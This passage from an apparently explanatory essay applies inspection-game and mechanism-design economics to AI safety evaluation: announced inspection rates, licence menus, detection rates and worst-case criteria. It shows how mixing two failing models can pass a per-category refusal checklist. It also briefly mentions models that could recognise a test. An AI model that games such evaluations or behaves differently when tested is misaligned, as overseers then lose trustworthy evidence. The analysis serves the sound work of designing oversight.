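At 30%, the announced rate even requires fewer inspections, because there are no false claims left to inspect. *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) also found, in a model of production contracts, that audits are more likely when the principal cannot commit to them.

Commitment also makes large penalties useful again. Raising the penalty above 4 without commitment reduced inspections but not lying. Once commitment has stopped the lying, a higher penalty reduces the inspections needed to deter it. At a penalty of 9, the evaluator would have to catch only 10% of false claims, and 187 inspections would be enough if 30% of models are dangerous.

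### Keeping the promise

Once nobody conceals anything, each of the 373 inspections in the 30% case lowers the evaluator's payoff by 1 and finds nothing, so the evaluator will be tempted to stop inspecting. The temptation is stronger because the evaluator gets 10 for exposing a false claim but nothing for preventing one.

*Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) illustrates the tension between trust and oversight with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration had come to trust manufacturers to certify their own aircraft, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes five months apart killed 346 people. A congressional investigation largely blamed the agency's inadequate oversight.

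An evaluator can make its promise harder to break. Wagner and Knoepfle suggest having one institution plan inspections and another carry them out, or choosing targets by sampling and keeping a public record. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee 1989) shows that a government that hands its tax audits to a manager, with simple incentives based on publicly observable totals, can do as well as one that can fully commit. Similarly, a funder could pay an AI evaluator for each inspection on a publicly drawn list, whether or not the evaluator finds anything.

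An inspector in a long relationship with a company may not need a formal commitment to keep inspecting. In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, a company that lets its standards slip cannot restore them at once, so the inspector can come on fixed dates. If the inspector misses a visit, the company notices and stops making an effort, which gives the inspector a reason to keep coming. These visits cost more than random inspections would under a binding promise. This setup fits a developer's security practices, which take time to repair, better than a single decision to release an AI model.

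### What the evaluator still has to know

An evaluator that announces its inspection rate doesn't need to know how common dangerous models are, but it still needs to know the detection rate. Suppose inspections by strong evaluators expose only 60% of false claims instead of 90%, and developers know this. At the announced rate, the evaluator then catches 13% of false claims. Lying is worth 0.33, so every developer with a dangerous model lies, and 26% of all models are dangerous and pass as safe, compared with only 7% in the original game, where the evaluator made no commitment. To allow for a detection rate as low as 60%, strong evaluators would have to inspect two thirds of claims, which takes 560 inspections.

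The evaluator also has to know what the developer stands to gain and lose. If the developer gains G from an undetected false claim and loses F from an exposed one, the evaluator has to catch a share G / (G + F) of false claims to deter them. If F is 4 and G is 2 instead of 1, that share is a third, and strong evaluators have to inspect 74% of claims. If G is 4, the share is a half, which even strong evaluators can't reach by inspecting every claim.

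Developers must also believe that a false claim has a 20% chance of being caught. A developer that thinks only 10% of evaluators are strong would expect to be caught 4% of the time at the announced rate, and would lie. Evaluators could avoid this problem if strong and weak evaluators each caught 20% of false claims. Strong evaluators would inspect 2/9 of claims, and weak ones, whose inspections expose 30% of false claims, would inspect 2/3. Developers would then do best by being honest whichever kind of evaluator they faced, which would satisfy the ex post requirement, and evaluators would no longer have to hide how good they were. But this takes 747 inspections, twice as many as before.

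### Test results as a type

An inspection in this game either exposes a danger or doesn't. Real tests give noisier evidence, such as the proportion of harmful requests that a model refuses. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a developer's type as a probability distribution over test results, meaning how often its model would produce each one. The developer knows this distribution, but the regulator sees only results drawn from it.

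The regulator charges an entry fee C and offers a menu of licences. The developer chooses a licence before the test and can then earn between 0 and R under it, depending on the evidence. The regulator wants every developer that breaks its requirement to expect no profit from any licence, and every other developer to expect a profit from at least one. Non-compliant developers then choose not to enter, so the regulator doesn't have to know how common they are.

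The simplest licence charges a fee C, then pays R if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails. It deters non-compliant developers if their chance of passing is at most C/R. One of Singh and colleagues' experiments has a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, which makes the limit 6%. If a frontier model could earn $10 billion and the fee was $10 million, the limit would be 0.1%, so the regulator would need an extremely reliable test or a much larger fee.

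### Mixing two failing models

Singh and colleagues prove that a fully successful menu exists if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a credal set, meaning a closed and convex set of distributions. The set describes what the regulator wants to keep out, not anyone's beliefs. Convexity requires every mixture of non-compliant distributions to be non-compliant too.

For example, suppose a regulator tests equal numbers of cyber and biology requests and requires a model to refuse more than 85% of each. A developer has two models, G and H, and a system that sends each request to one of them at random.

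| | Cyber requests refused | Biology requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model G | 100% | 80% |
| Model H | 80% | 100% |
| Random mixture | 90% | 90% |

G and H both fail the requirement, but the mixture meets it even though neither model has improved. Redesigning the licence would not help, because the mixture's expected earnings under any licence are the average of what G and H would earn. If neither can earn back the fee, the mixture can't either. A single model that refuses 90% of both kinds of request produces the same evidence as the mixture, so a regulator that deters G and H also excludes this compliant model.

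The problem arises because the requirement is a checklist. The distributions that fail on cyber form a convex set, and so do those that fail on biology. A developer is non-compliant if it fails on either, so the non-compliant distributions are the union of the two sets, which usually isn't convex. A safety framework with separate limits for each danger has the same form.

Singh and colleagues offer two solutions. First, the regulator could also ban every mixture of failing distributions. In the example, a model's two refusal rates would then have to average more than 92.5%, which excludes some models that meet both original limits. Second, the regulator could set a single limit on a weighted average, which it can always enforce. But with a limit of 85% on the simple average, G would qualify despite its weakness on biology.

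The theorem is less restrictive if the regulator can collect many independent answers. It could send 1,000 requests of each kind and grant the licence only if the system refused at least 875 of each. G and H would almost never qualify, and a system that refused 90% of each kind would qualify about 99% of the time. The test still isn't perfect by Singh and colleagues' definition, because a developer could toss one coin and submit either G or H for the whole test. That developer would meet both limits on average, but no licence that deters G and H could attract it. Shutting it out seems acceptable.

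The experiments are small. In the first, the regulator bans three distributions over three possible results, each giving 30% to a different result and 35% to each of the other two. A developer that mixes them equally produces each result a third of the time. A regulator that only checks this mixture against each of the three banned distributions grants a licence, while one that also bans mixtures does not.

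The second experiment used photographs of birds, and most waterbirds in the training data appeared in front of water. A model trained to do well on its worst group of images earned the maximum of 250, while an ordinary model that often relied on the background never earned back its fee of 15. But the regulator had built its set of banned distributions from that same ordinary model, so this was an easy test. A third experiment simulated a limit on unfair differences between two groups. The regulator's measure overstates such differences, which can keep out developers close to the limit. None of the experiments involved a frontier model or a model that could recognise a test.

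### Choosing for the worst case

A regulator who cannot give one probability may still be able to give a range. Zhang and Zhou (2025) argue that some of the uncertainty policymakers face is unquantifiable or too complex to form beliefs about. In such cases, many economists use the maximin criterion, which selects the rule with the best worst-case result. Novikov describes how Soviet researchers led by V. N. Burkov, whose work on planning in organisations began in 1969, represented unknown types by a set without probabilities and judged a plan by its worst result over that set.

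The table compares the announced inspection rate with no inspections, again for 2,400 models. Each inspection counts as a loss of 1 to the public, and each dangerous model that passes as safe counts as a loss of 5.

| Share of models that are dangerous | Loss with no inspections | Loss with the announced rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | 528 |
| 4% | 480 | 512 |
| 5% | 600 | 507 |
| 30% | 3,600 | 373 |

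If the regulator is sure only that the share lies between 1% and 30%, the worst loss is 3,600 without inspections and 528 with them, so it inspects. If the range is 1% to 4%, the worst loss is 480 without inspections and 528 with them, so it doesn't inspect. If the range extends to 5%, it inspects again. People who could not agree on a prior may find it just as hard to agree on where the range should end.

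Another criterion is to minimise the greatest regret, where regret is the difference between a rule's loss and the loss from the best rule for the true share. If the share can be anywhere from 1% to 5%, a regulator's regret is at most 93 if it doesn't inspect, but can reach 408 if it does. A regulator using this criterion therefore doesn't inspect, while one using maximin does. *Distributionally Robust Contract Design with Deferred Inspection* (2025) prefers regret when the designer knows only the range of types, because the designer's worst payoff then always occurs when everyone has the lowest type.

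A Bayesian would object that both criteria ignore useful evidence. If good records put the share at 1%, the announced rate costs 528 to prevent a loss of 120. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) shows that mechanisms satisfying its refined worst-case criteria are also optimal in the limit of some sequence of Bayesian priors. A cautious regulator therefore behaves much like a Bayesian with a pessimistic prior, and a Bayesian can reasonably ask the regulator to justify that pessimism.

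The objection is strong for used cars but weaker for frontier models. If developers release twenty models a year, the chance that none is dangerous is 82% if 1% of models are dangerous and 36% if 5% are. A year without a dangerous model is therefore weak evidence about which rate is right. *Robust Procurement* (2025) suggests a compromise in which a buyer uses its prior only to choose among rules that already give the best worst-case guarantee. A regulator could do the same if several inspection plans gave equal protection in the worst case.

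### Access instead of inference

An evaluator can also try to learn the private information directly, through an embedded assessment. In the inspection game, a developer gains nothing by lying once the evaluator knows that its model is dangerous, and neither side then needs a prior about that model. But the evaluator needs access to every model, including the safe ones. For 2,400 models, this costs less than the 373 inspections only if access to one model costs less than about 16% of an inspection. Access on the scale of METR's long visit to Anthropic would need other benefits to justify it, such as finding dangers that nobody had listed.

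These rules also burden developers. Singh and colleagues note that trade-secret protections often prevent regulators from getting a model's weights and training details. Confidential access solves part of this problem, but the public and other regulators still have to rely on what the evaluator reports.

Working closely with a developer can also threaten an evaluator's independence. *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarree, 2006) shows that an auditor can be useless if the company can compromise it fairly easily, even when sanctions for fraud are very severe. In the model, this creates a demand for independent external auditors.

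Access to a few developers could help evaluators set inspection rates for the rest. The rate they announce depends on how often inspectors find a danger that is present and on how much a launch is worth to the developer, and an outside evaluator would have to guess both. An embedded evaluator could estimate the first by giving inspectors models with dangers that the developer's staff already know about and counting how many the inspectors find. It could estimate the second from internal documents on how much a month's delay costs the company.
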